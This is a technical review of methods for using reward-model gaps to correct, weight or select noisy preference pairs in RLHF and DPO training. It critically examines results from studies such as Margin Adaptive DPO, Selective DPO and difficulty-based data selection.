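On all three versions, the baseline's accuracy peaked near the end of the first pass and then fell markedly. The margin model's accuracy followed the same pattern but fell less. Accuracy stayed stable throughout for the models trained with flips, flips plus margin, or LSAM. The baseline's accuracy also declined late in training on the summarization data.

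Most developers would stop training before that decline. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually train a reward model for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. The group trained for two or three passes to observe overfitting, but used the reward models from the end of the first pass to train its chat models. The stability of the treated models is therefore useful mainly to someone who trains for longer than usual or cannot tell when to stop.

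On the original labels, the baseline's peak accuracy was higher than that of the denoising methods. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the baseline fitting noise, since it had no such lead on the two versions cleaned with GPT-4. That explanation requires the errors to be systematic, with patterns shared by the training and validation sets, because learning random mistakes in one set does not help a model predict different random mistakes in the other. Alternatively, the denoising methods may have reversed some correct labels, so the models trained with them lost useful information.

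The choice of validation labels matters a lot. Where GPT-4 and the annotator disagree, a reward model's ranking matches exactly one of them, so its accuracies on the two sets of labels add up to 1 + g(2a − 1), where g is the share of pairs on which GPT-4 and the annotators agree and a is the accuracy on those pairs. With accuracies of roughly 0.70 and 0.69 on the two sets and 0.81 on the agreed pairs, g is about 0.63. GPT-4 and the annotators therefore seem to disagree on more than a third of the pairs, while the reward models' accuracies differ by only a few points.

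### Chat models trained against them

The group then trained chat models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a language model to earn higher scores from a reward model. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts from its starting point. The group left this penalty out of all its runs, which is a harder test of the reward model because its flaws become easier to exploit.

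Wang and colleagues report that PPO was more stable on HH-RLHF with the denoised reward models. The policy moved steadily away from its starting point, and its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model, did not fluctuate drastically. However, the perplexities plotted for all methods lie between about 1.008 and 1.016, so even the less stable runs varied little in absolute terms. The researchers saw no notable instability with any method on the summarization data. They did not repeat the comparison with the penalty switched on, so the benefit for ordinary training is unknown.

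GPT-4-turbo then compared each chat model with vanilla RLHF, a chat model trained against the baseline reward model. Each entry gives the treated model's wins, ties and losses on 100 prompts.

| Task | Adaptive margin | Label flip | Flip plus margin | LSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 22 / 72 / 6 | 66 / 24 / 10 | 59 / 35 / 6 | 69 / 24 / 7 |
| Helpfulness | 21 / 58 / 21 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 28 / 56 / 16 | 24 / 60 / 16 |
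| Summaries of Reddit posts | 65 / 10 / 25 | 53 / 5 / 42 | 67 / 8 / 25 | 64 / 8 / 28 |
| Summaries of news articles | 49 / 15 / 36 | 53 / 12 / 35 | 52 / 14 / 34 | 61 / 5 / 34 |

The harmlessness gains are large, especially for the three treatments that reverse labels. The group suggests that much of the noise in HH-RLHF concerns harmful prompts. On helpfulness, the margin and the flip each won as often as they lost. Flip plus margin did best, with 28 wins and 16 losses, but two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

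For summaries of Reddit posts, by contrast, the margin did well by itself and the flip added little. Wang and colleagues attribute this to lower noise in the summarization data. That is plausible, since a smaller share of its pairs have a negative mean gap and there are probably fewer wrong labels for a flip to fix. On the news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which were not part of the training data, only LSAM's lead is too large to be explained by the choice of 100 prompts.

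An answer can win on harmlessness even when the other answer is harmless too, because GPT-4 was told to choose the more helpful and more harmless response. The prompts come from a collection of deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior. In one example from the paper, a homeless person wants to live in a Walmart. The vanilla RLHF model apologizes and says it cannot provide any information, while the treated model advises against it and suggests local organizations that help people find shelter. The second answer is clearly better, but mainly because it is more helpful. Some of LSAM's 69 wins may be of this kind.

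The group also ran two general benchmarks. MT-Bench scores answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard compares a model's answers to difficult requests with the baseline's answers, and a score of 50 means they are equally good.

| Reward model training | MT-Bench score | MT-Bench win rate | Arena-Hard | Average length in tokens (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss (vanilla RLHF) | 5.82 | 50.0% | 50.0 | 338 |
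| Label flip | 6.22 | 58.4% | 55.2 | 364 |
| Adaptive margin | 6.11 | 56.6% | 53.8 | 356 |
| Flip plus margin | 6.27 | 55.3% | 52.0 | 366 |
| LSAM | 6.32 | 56.3% | 55.3 | 386 |

Every treatment beat the baseline on both benchmarks. LSAM had the highest MT-Bench score, but the plain flip had the highest MT-Bench win rate and nearly tied LSAM on Arena-Hard. Adding the margin to the flip lowered the Arena-Hard score by about three points. These results suggest that flipping the lowest tenth achieves most of the gain from the more elaborate treatments.

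All the treated models also wrote longer answers than the baseline, and LSAM's were the longest, by 14%. Language-model judges often favor longer answers, so length may explain some of the improvement. It cannot explain all the differences, because the flip and flip-plus-margin models scored three points apart with answers of nearly the same length.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their evaluations may not be stringent, because there is no clean set of human preferences to test against. The published comparisons between chat models use GPT-4's judgments, though human annotators who repeated them mostly agreed. GPT-4 also labeled the validation data, so if it shares a bias with the ensemble, both the measure of preference strength and the resulting chat models could look better than people would find them. The study also reports no repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell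 how much of the difference between two treatments is due to the random seed.

Training ten reward models is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a developer does it only once and keeps the resulting gaps in the dataset. For HH-RLHF, the *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned* lists the mean gap for every pair, so a developer can apply any of these treatments without training an ensemble. For new data, the group suggests low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

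The Fudan group had the resources to test only 7-billion-parameter models. Larger reward models may already make better use of plain labels, and so gain less from a margin. The benefit of a margin may also shrink as the dataset grows, which is why Meta's Llama 3 team stopped using one. Flipping might keep more of its benefit, since a wrong label is still wrong for a larger model, but the Fudan experiments don't show whether wrong labels would mislead a larger model as easily.

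## Margins and weights from a separate reward model

The Fudan group used its reward gaps to train better reward models. A developer can also use the gaps from a single reward model to control how much a policy learns from each original pair under DPO. The human labels stay unchanged, and the gap enters the loss as a pair weight or a margin. Researchers disagree about whether a pair with a large gap should count for more or less.

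### Margin Adaptive DPO

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) argues that the policy should learn less from pairs with a large gap between the two responses. Ordinary DPO uses one value of β for every pair. Work on an earlier method, β-DPO, had found that pairs with a large gap do better with a high β, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, and pairs with a small gap do better with a low one. Rho's explanation is that obvious preferences teach the policy little and make it overconfident, while subtle ones carry information that a cautious update would miss.

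The method has two steps. The developer trains an ordinary reward model on the preference pairs, then freezes it and computes its gap g for each pair. The policy then trains on the loss −w(g) log σ(d), where d is the policy's implicit reward gap. The weight depends on a coefficient c:

c(|g|) = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + k e^(λ(|g| − τ))), with k = (c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min)

w(g) = σ(c(|g|) g) / σ(g) if g > −τ, and w(g) = 1 if g ≤ −τ.

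The threshold τ separates hard pairs from easy ones. The coefficient is close to c_max for gaps near zero, exactly 1 at the threshold, and close to c_min for very large gaps. λ sets how sharply it changes in between. The table uses c_max = 4 and τ = 7, as in one of Rho's experiments, with c_min = 0.25 and λ = 1.

| Reward model's gap g | Coefficient c | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (small) | 3.98 | 0.880 / 0.622 = 1.41 |
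| 3 (medium) | 3.74 | 1.05 |
| 10 (large) | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 3.98 | 0.32 |
| −3 | 3.74 | 0.0003 |
| −10 | 0.30 | 1 |

For positive gaps, both sigmoids in the ratio lie between one half and one, so the weight stays between one half and two whatever the settings. An obvious pair therefore keeps at least half its weight even when c_min is near zero, a setting that Rho describes as making the model ignore obvious preferences almost entirely.

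The large changes are on pairs where the reward model disagrees with the label. At a gap of −3, the weight is close to zero, which in effect drops the pair. At −7 and below, where the reward model contradicts the label most strongly, the pair has its full weight again and the method trains on it normally. Rho added this cutoff for stability, because the ratio would otherwise become very large, reaching about 1,080 at a gap of −10.

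### The gap at which the policy settles

Rho shows that the policy should end up with an implicit gap of c times the reward model's gap. Suppose many people label the same pair and the reward model's gap g is correct, so that a share σ(g) of them choose the first response. Each of their votes has weight σ(cg)/σ(g), and each opposing vote has weight σ(−cg)/σ(−g). Multiplying each weight by its share of votes gives a total of σ(cg) for the first response and σ(−cg) for the second. This is equivalent to training with a soft label of σ(cg), so the policy's gap settles at cg.

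Amplification is designed to overstate close preferences. It turns a gap of 0.5 into a gap of 1.99, so when people split 62% to 38%, the resulting policy's implicit preference is 88% to 12%.

The result does not hold above the threshold, although Rho states it for every pair. There the opposing votes have a weight of 1, so the terms no longer cancel, and the final gap is g + log w. When g is 10, the final gap is 9.95, while Rho's formula gives 2.96. Since the weight cannot fall below one half, damping can lower the final gap by at most log 2, or 0.69.

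The derivation also needs each pair to have votes for both responses. Most pairs have only one label, so the policy can approach Rho's target only by generalizing across similar pairs.

### Results on summaries and film reviews

The first version of the study, from October 2025, trained a model with 270 million parameters to write positive film reviews. A scoring model generated the preference labels. The average reward was 33.3% higher than β-DPO's on high-quality data, 20.8% higher on medium-quality data and 10.5% higher on low-quality data.

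A later revision used human labels and a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rho trained both the reward model and the policy on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries, then had Gemini 3 Flash compare summaries of 1,000 held-out posts. Rho ran each comparison in both orders, and a summary won only if Gemini chose it both times. The net win rate is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

Across five sampling temperatures, Margin Adaptive DPO had a net win rate of 31% to 35% against plain DPO and 65% to 68% against IPO, which trains every pair toward the same target gap. Its net win rate was 2.2% to 11.3% against β-DPO, which sets β for each batch from the policy's own gaps. With 1,000 posts, a result near 2.2% could easily be due to chance.

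Rho also tested the two halves of the method separately, against the original Qwen model:

| Training | Net win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 42.0% to 44.9% |
| Weights only for gaps of at least τ in size ("regularization only") | 48.3% to 52.4% |
| Weights only for gaps smaller than τ in size ("amplification only") | 80.0% to 83.0% |

Rho concludes that learning aggressively from subtle preferences matters most. But the "amplification only" version also keeps the near-zero weights on pairs with moderately negative gaps. With the settings in the earlier table, amplification raises a pair's weight by at most about 40%, while a negative gap can reduce it almost to zero. The Fudan ensemble gave about 15% of its summarization pairs a negative mean gap, so these low weights could affect a lot of data. Much of the improvement may therefore come from dropping pairs with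 doubtful labels. Running plain DPO without those pairs would show how much.

### When the reward model is poor

Rho did not directly test how the method performs with a poor reward model. The low-quality film-review data probably produced a worse reward model, and the method's lead was smallest on that data. But the policy was also learning from worse data, so the reward model may not be the reason for the smaller lead.

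In a stress test in the summarization study, Rho swapped the labels of pairs with a gap above the threshold. These pairs amounted to 30% of the training data, and the swap made their gaps strongly negative. Without the cutoff at −τ, the gradients grew by orders of magnitude. With it, they stayed close to those of plain DPO. This shows that the cutoff prevents a numerical failure, but Rho measured only gradients, not summary quality. The cutoff also gave the swapped labels full weight, even though their negative gaps indicated that they were wrong.

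A theorem in the paper bounds how much an inaccurate reward model can change the loss on any pair. Part of the bound is proportional to √(δ/N), where δ is the number of reward-model parameters and N is the number of pairs. Even low-rank adaptation usually trains millions of parameters, far more than the 97,712 pairs here, so this ratio is not small.

The bound also multiplies that term by 1/γ = 2 + e^(−4α) + e^(4α), where α is the largest absolute value a reward score can have. A gap can reach the threshold of 7 only if α is at least 3.5, which makes the multiplier at least 1.2 million. Another term shrinks with more data only if the reward is linear in the model's parameters. Every weight lies between zero and two, so changing the reward model can change a pair's loss by at most twice its plain DPO loss. For a neural network, the theorem's guarantee is probably much weaker than this limit.

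The theorem also assumes that the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model with some true set of parameters, and it measures the reward model's error relative to those parameters. Any systematic label error would therefore be part of the "true" parameters, and a reward model that learned it would count as accurate.

### Giving large gaps more weight

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at Nanjing University made the opposite choice, giving more weight to pairs with larger gaps. In *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, they multiply each pair's loss by g^α, where g is the gap and α is 0.5 or 1. When α is 0.5, gaps of 0.5, 3 and 10 give weights of 0.71, 1.73 and 3.16. They reason that training should concentrate on important differences instead of minor ones.

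They tested this on HH-RLHF with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. A reward model not used for the weighting gave the original model's answers an average score of −1.068. Plain DPO raised this to −1.010 and weighted DPO raised it to −0.961, so the weights nearly doubled a small gain. The formula needs an extra rule for negative gaps. With α = 1, a negative gap gives a negative weight, which pushes the policy against the label without weakening. With α = 0.5, the weight is not a real number.

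*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for weights that grow with the reward gap. In reinforcement learning, a pair of outcomes contributes to the policy update in proportion to the difference in their rewards, and the standard preference loss lacks that factor. The argument is strongest where a program can calculate the reward exactly, as it often can in combinatorial problems, because a learned reward model's largest gaps may partly reflect its own errors.

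The disagreement with Margin Adaptive DPO is smaller in practice than it sounds, because that method barely reduces the weight of large positive gaps, at least with the settings in the table. It has its strongest effect on labels to which the reward model assigns a low probability. Rho did not include the Nanjing method as a baseline, so it is unclear which treatment of large gaps is better.

### The same gap as a margin or a weight

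If the reward model gives a pair a gap of 3, a developer could use that number as a weight or as a margin. The table shows how strongly each option pushes the policy as the policy's own gap grows.

| Policy's gap | Plain loss | Weight of 3 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

The weight makes the push stronger at the start, but the push still fades over nearly the same range of gaps as under the plain loss. The margin shifts that whole range up by three units. If we treat a push below 0.05 as effectively zero, it reaches that point at a gap of 2.94 with the plain loss, 4.08 with the weight and 5.94 with the margin.

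Once the gap is large, a weight of w acts like a margin of log w. Matching the effect of a margin of 3 late in training would take a weight of about 20, which would give the pair a push of 10 at the start. A margin is therefore better suited to widening the final separation, and a weight to changing how much influence a pair has. A low weight is also safer for a doubtful label, because it limits the push at every gap.

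Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) add a margin to the DPO loss in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to score the reviews and the logarithm of the score gap as the margin. This margin is negative for any score gap below 1. When the policy's gap is zero, the push on a pair with score gap g is g/(1 + g), or 0.09 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.66 for a gap of 1.9. The margin reduces the push on close pairs much more than it increases the push on clear ones.

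The logarithm of the gap worked better than the raw gap. With the logarithm, the policy reached a reward of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4 from the starting model, while with the raw gap it reached that reward at a divergence of about 1. Amini and colleagues add that the right scaling may depend on the task.

### The 2024 reward-margin study

Margins can also help train the reward model itself. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (April 2024), Qin, Feng and Yang tried to do this without human strength ratings or a second model. They first had GPT-4 rate part of HH-RLHF on a four-level scale like Meta's. Using those ratings as margins raised a reward model's accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set from 60.8% to 61.7%.

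To avoid rating every pair, they then took the margin from the reward model's confidence during training. They computed the mean gap μ for each batch, then used the loss −log σ(d − μ) for pairs with a gap below μ and the plain loss for the others.

This margin is the same for every below-average pair in a batch, so it does not estimate how strong each preference is. If the mean gap is 1, a pair with a gap of 0.99 gets a push of 0.50 and a pair with a gap of 1.01 gets 0.27. The margin also slightly increases the push on a wrongly labeled pair with a gap of −3, from 0.95 to 0.98, although Qin and colleagues suggest that margins reduce the effect of noisy labels. The Fudan adaptive margin would be negative for a pair that its ensemble ranked against the label.

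Accuracy still improved in all 30 combinations of five models and six datasets. The average gain was 2.1 percentage points for the smallest model, Pythia-410M, and 0.4 for the largest, Llama-7B-chat. Pythia's gain on HH-RLHF, from 58.9% to 65.2%, was by far the largest. Every model trained for a single pass, and the margin increases the push on all below-average pairs, so the small model may simply have learned faster.

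As a downstream test, they used each reward model to pick the best of up to 256 responses from a policy. The selected responses beat the baseline more than half the time. With the smaller policy, the win rate peaked at 64 responses for the Pythia-410M reward model and at 8 for Pythia-2.8B, then leveled off or fell. These results combine the effect of the margin with the benefit of choosing from more responses, so they are weak evidence about the margin alone.

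### Putting gaps on a common scale

Two reward models can rank every response identically but give very different gaps. One may have trained for longer, which widens gaps under the Bradley-Terry loss, or may have learned to predict ratings on a fixed scale. If the second model's gaps are twice as wide, a pair with a gap of −4 under the first model has a gap of −8 under the second. With the settings used earlier, Margin Adaptive DPO gives this pair a weight below 0.0001 under the first model and exactly 1 under the second.

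Fixed cutoffs also depend on the scorer's scale. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the required gap in rubric scores from one point to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. A developer who reused a cutoff with a differently scaled scorer could accidentally discard most of the data.

For weights proportional to the gap, dividing by the average gap is enough, because it cancels any common factor. *DAMA* (2025), a method for models that handle images as well as text, divides the policy's own gaps by their running average. A margin also has to match the units of the loss it enters. In DPO, a margin of 3 corresponds to a difference of 30 between the two responses' log-probability ratios when β = 0.1, and 300 when β = 0.01.

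A more informative approach is to divide each gap g by a constant T, chosen so that σ(g/T) matches how often people prefer the first response on held-out pairs. A scaled gap of 2 then means an 88% preference for the first response, whichever reward model produced it.

One constant may still not suit every prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same scale for every pair, so *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) gives each pair its own scaling parameter when training the reward model. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why labels alone cannot determine the scale. If the true reward gap and the annotators' noise both double, people make the same choices with the same probabilities. A gap of 2 estimated from labels could therefore be a small difference that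 people judge consistently or a large one that they judge inconsistently.

One method learns a scale for each prompt and combines it with margins from human strength ratings. The required gap between responses depends on the order in which the margin and scale are applied. With a margin of 2 and a scale of 2, subtracting the margin before dividing by the scale keeps the required gap at 2 and makes the loss change more gradually around that point. Dividing first raises the required gap to 4, so the policy must separate responses further on the prompts where judgments are least reliable.

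### Treating the estimate as fixed truth

A frozen reward model gives a single estimate of the reward gap for each pair. Suppose it estimates a gap of 2, but the true gap is equally likely to be 0 or 4. The corresponding preference probabilities are 50% and 98%, which average 74%, whereas treating the gap as exactly 2 would give 88%. Developers should therefore usually shrink uncertain gaps toward zero before turning them into soft labels or margins, but a single reward model cannot show which gaps are uncertain.

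In Rho's summarization study, the reward model was trained on the same labels it later scored, so pairs whose wrong labels it had memorized would keep or gain weight. Each pair in that dataset has a human confidence score, which could be used to check whether larger gaps correspond to more confident judgments.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, tested how much an accurate estimate could help. They used Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B reward model in place of a human judge, so the true score of every response was known. One version of their method trains the policy's gap between two responses to match the judge's gap, multiplied by a constant. On held-out prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its starting point 69.1% of the time, compared with 70.5% for plain DPO. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.7% and 81.7%.

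Knowing the exact strength of each preference thus gave no advantage over knowing only which response was better. Every label agreed with the judge, so the experiment does not show whether gaps help when labels are wrong. It does suggest that gaps are more promising for correcting or dropping wrong labels than for measuring the strength of correct ones.

The same study shows what can happen when the estimate is wrong. Sun and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter model generate new responses during training, which were then scored. When trained on the true judge's scores, the model beat its starting point 78.6% of the time. When trained on scores from a reward model that had learned from the judge's preferences, it did so only 57.3% of the time. In that second case the learned scores kept rising while the true ones fell, so a developer who watched only the learned scores would have seen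 steady improvement. The risk is lower when a reward model only weights a fixed set of pairs, because the policy cannot search for new responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

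## Dropping the hardest pairs or keeping only them

Two methods give each pair a weight of one or zero. Each ranks the pairs in a dataset using the implicit reward gaps of models trained with DPO, keeps some of them, and trains on those with the ordinary loss. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, drop the pairs that a model learns last, because they think these pairs are too hard for it. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep only the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, because they expect those pairs to teach the model the most. Both studies report results that match or beat training on all the data.

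### Learned step and held-out loss

Gao and colleagues define difficulty by the learned step, the point in training after which a model reliably favors the chosen response. If d_t is a pair's implicit reward gap after t steps, then

learned step = the smallest t such that d_s > 0.4 for every s > t.

They measure this only on pairs outside the training data, so a pair cannot look easy just because the model trained on it. Their training runs use a β of 0.01, so a gap of 0.4 means that training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by 40.

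They tracked 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs built from language-model ratings. The 40 training runs used four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten samples of the training data for each model. The learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and the models learned the pairs in much the same order from run to run.

Finding the learned step requires testing the model after every update, which takes too much compute for a whole dataset. The researchers instead use held-out loss, the ordinary DPO loss on a pair under a model not trained on that pair.

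To get a held-out loss for each pair, they split the dataset at random into two halves, train one model on each half, and score every pair with the model trained on the other half. They do this three times with new splits, which gives six models and three losses per pair, and then average the losses. They call the six models "reference models", but these are separate from the frozen reference model in the DPO loss. The general technique is called cross-fitting. Here it takes about as much compute as three training runs on the full dataset, and it keeps a wrong label from looking correct just because a model memorized it.

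Held-out loss was a good substitute for the learned step. The two had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 in each of the four models.

The loss falls as the gap rises, so sorting pairs from highest to lowest loss is the same as sorting them from lowest to highest signed gap, apart from small effects of averaging. Selective DPO drops the kind of pairs that Qi and colleagues keep.

### What dropping them achieved

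Gao and colleagues first trained each of four models in three ways: on all the data in random order, on all the data sorted from easy to hard, and on only the easier part in random order. The easier part was half of UltraFeedback, or 60% of Argilla-7k, a smaller dataset with more careful labels. Models trained on the sorted data improved at first, then got worse as they reached the hardest pairs. Training on the easier part worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so most of the benefit comes from leaving out the hard pairs.

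Selective DPO trains on the easier half of UltraFeedback in order of difficulty. The table compares it with plain DPO trained on all the data. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a version of GPT-4. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems.

| Measure (%) | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO |
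|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K | 30.4 | 14.5 | 54.8 | 48.8 |

The paper's headline gain of "9–16%" on AlpacaEval 2 is in percentage points of raw win rate, which more than doubled for Mistral. The length-controlled gains are smaller, at 12.0 and 6.7 points, and the researchers acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favor longer responses. They also chose to keep half of UltraFeedback after seeing results on the same AlpacaEval prompts, though with a different judge, which probably inflates the method's scores a little. The plain DPO scores on the three chat benchmarks come from an earlier study.

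The fall on GSM8K shows a drawback of the rule. Math problems are common among the harder pairs, so dropping those pairs removes much of the math from training. Mistral also often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the benchmark does not accept. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought Mistral's score back up to 28.6.

A later replication found less consistent gains. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, trained Selective DPO using the released held-out losses and judged the answers with GPT-4.1. On Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO raised the raw win rate from plain DPO's 16.8% to 30.4% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 9.4% to 8.9%. On Mistral-7B, the raw rate rose from 4.7% to 5.5% and the length-controlled rate fell from 5.1% to 3.9%. The original length-controlled gains may therefore depend on the judge or on details of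 the training run.

### What the failed flip implies

Gao and colleagues tested whether the hardest pairs do harm because their labels are wrong. They flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs and trained Mistral-7B on the result, but the model's performance still dropped. The drop also persisted when they changed the learning rate or mixed random pairs into every batch to make the shift from easy to hard less abrupt. They conclude that label noise is not the main cause and that pairs with a high loss are often difficult but correctly labeled.

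However, flipping 40% of a dataset is a coarse test. Even if 30% of those labels were wrong, flipping them all would still raise the dataset's error rate by 16 percentage points. The result is good evidence that most of the hardest labels are correct, but a large minority could be wrong. It also doesn't distinguish pairs that are too hard for the model from pairs on which people would split evenly, since flipping helps with neither.

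The label errors may be concentrated at the very end of the ranking. The Fudan group flipped only the lowest tenth of its pairs and got better reward models for training. Gao and colleagues looked at a few Argilla pairs at different points in their own ranking. Those about 60% of the way up had correct labels but required skills such as adding very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. They considered two of the three pairs with the highest loss mislabeled. Flipping just the last few percent would have been more informative.

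A more selective correction, flipping the UltraFeedback labels that disagreed with the scores of the reward model ArmoRM, raised the raw win rate of plain DPO by 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama, far less than dropping half the data did.

The examples also suggest that held-out loss partly measures how far a label departs from the dataset's usual pattern. In the three easiest Argilla pairs, the rejected response is written in the voice of an excited child, full of giggles and bouncing. In one of the hardest, the chosen response has a similar voice and the rejected one is a plain "Yes." A model that has learned from the easy pairs to avoid this style will have a high loss on the hard one, even if it interprets the question correctly.

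### Does a larger model benefit from harder pairs?

The researchers' best evidence that difficulty depends on the model comes from training Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla data, sorted from easy to hard. They fitted a parabola to the win rate over the course of training and took its peak as the best share of the data to use. The peak was at 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the middle size and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

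We would expect this if larger models can learn from harder pairs, but wrong labels could produce a similar trend. A larger model should be better at ranking pairs, so more of the wrong labels would end up at the far end of its ranking, and it could train on more of the data before reaching them. Checking the labels between the 64% and 81% points by hand would help distinguish the two explanations.

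Results also conflict for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares a model's attempts at the same problem. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) finds that nearly all the benefit comes from problems the base model gets wrong. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) finds that models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters do as well when trained on only the easier problems as on the full set. Wrong preference labels cannot explain the disagreement when a program can check the answers, so model size may well matter.

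Unlike DPO, GRPO has a safeguard against examples that are too hard for the model. If all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, they receive the same reward and the problem has no effect on the update. In DPO, the pairs that the model ranks wrongly get the most weight in the update, whether or not the model can learn the distinction.

### The case for the smallest gaps

Qi and colleagues rank the data without training any new models. They compute the implicit gap for every pair using a Llama-3 model already trained with DPO and the checkpoint from before that training. They then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. For the Skywork dataset, ranking the data and running DPO on the selected pairs took 83 minutes, while DPO on all the data took 126.

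They note that the loss gives a pair a smaller gradient as its gap grows. The entropy of the model's predicted preference, a measure of its uncertainty, is highest at a gap of zero. They therefore conclude that pairs with small gaps have both the strongest gradients and the most information.

The researchers assume that gaps are zero or positive and call negative gaps undesirable, but they rank pairs by the signed gap, so pairs on which the selecting model prefers the rejected response come first. At a gap of −3, the push is even stronger than at zero. The entropy, however, is only 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit at zero, because the model strongly favors the rejected response rather than being unsure between the two.

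If more than a tenth of the pairs in a dataset have negative gaps, every pair this method keeps has a negative gap. This could easily happen, since about a quarter of the HH-RLHF training pairs had a negative mean gap under the Fudan ensemble.

The calculation also describes the selector's gradients, but the pairs are used to train another model. A new DPO policy initially gives every pair the same gradient weight, regardless of the selector's results. The argument therefore also requires that the same pairs be hard for both models.

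### Results on four datasets

Qi and colleagues tested the rule on SHP, a set of 385,000 human preferences, and on three datasets with automatically generated labels: Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow. They trained a reward model from Gemma-2-2B and a DPO policy from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model. The table gives the reward model's overall score on RewardBench and the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

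| Dataset | RewardBench: smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All data | AlpacaEval 2: smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.706 | 0.688 | 0.701 | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 0.759 | 0.719 | 0.781 | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.733 | 0.702 | 0.739 | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.756 | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Reward models trained on the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps beat those trained on a random tenth everywhere in the table. They did slightly worse than models trained on all the data on three of the four datasets, which is still a good result for a tenth of the pairs. However, the printed overall scores do not match the averages of the four category scores, and simple averages would put the selected tenth ahead of the full data on UltraFeedback and RLHFlow too.

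The differences between the policies are small. A win rate of 18% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so most of the individual leads could be due to chance. On Skywork, even training on a random tenth of the pairs beat training on all of them, so some of the advantage over full training probably comes from using less data, regardless of which pairs are kept.

Keeping only the hardest pairs can hurt reasoning, which is the method's clearest weakness, just as dropping them can hurt math. On Skywork, the reward model's reasoning score was 0.835 with all the data and 0.614 with the tenth of pairs that had the smallest gaps. A random tenth scored 0.634, so almost all of that loss comes from using so few pairs. On RLHFlow, the score was 0.772 with all the data, 0.756 with a random tenth and 0.699 with the smallest-gap tenth, so most of the loss there comes from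 the selection rule.

The researchers also varied the share of SHP that they kept:

| Share of SHP kept, smallest gaps first | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.628 |
| 10% | 0.706 |
| 15% | 0.711 |
| 20% | 0.708 |
| 30% | 0.698 |
| 50% | 0.699 |
| 100% | 0.701 |

The score hardly changes with the share of pairs kept from 10% upward, but it is far lower at 5%. Five percent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, more than twice the number in the 10% subset of Skywork, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation. More likely, many of the pairs with the lowest gaps have wrong or unhelpful labels, and the next 5% of the ranking compensates for them. This fits the objection to signed ranking. Dropping the bottom 5% and keeping the next 10% would test it directly.

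Length may account for part of the benefit. The implicit gap adds up differences over every token, so long responses can have more extreme gaps. The selected Skywork responses were about 7% longer than average. Choosing the longest tenth of the pairs gave a RewardBench score of 0.730, just over a quarter of the improvement that selecting by implicit gap gave over a random tenth.

### The baseline called SDPO

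Qi and colleagues include a baseline they call SDPO and cite Gao and colleagues for it. Training on the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps beat SDPO on all four datasets in both tasks. This comparison looks like a direct test of the two rules.

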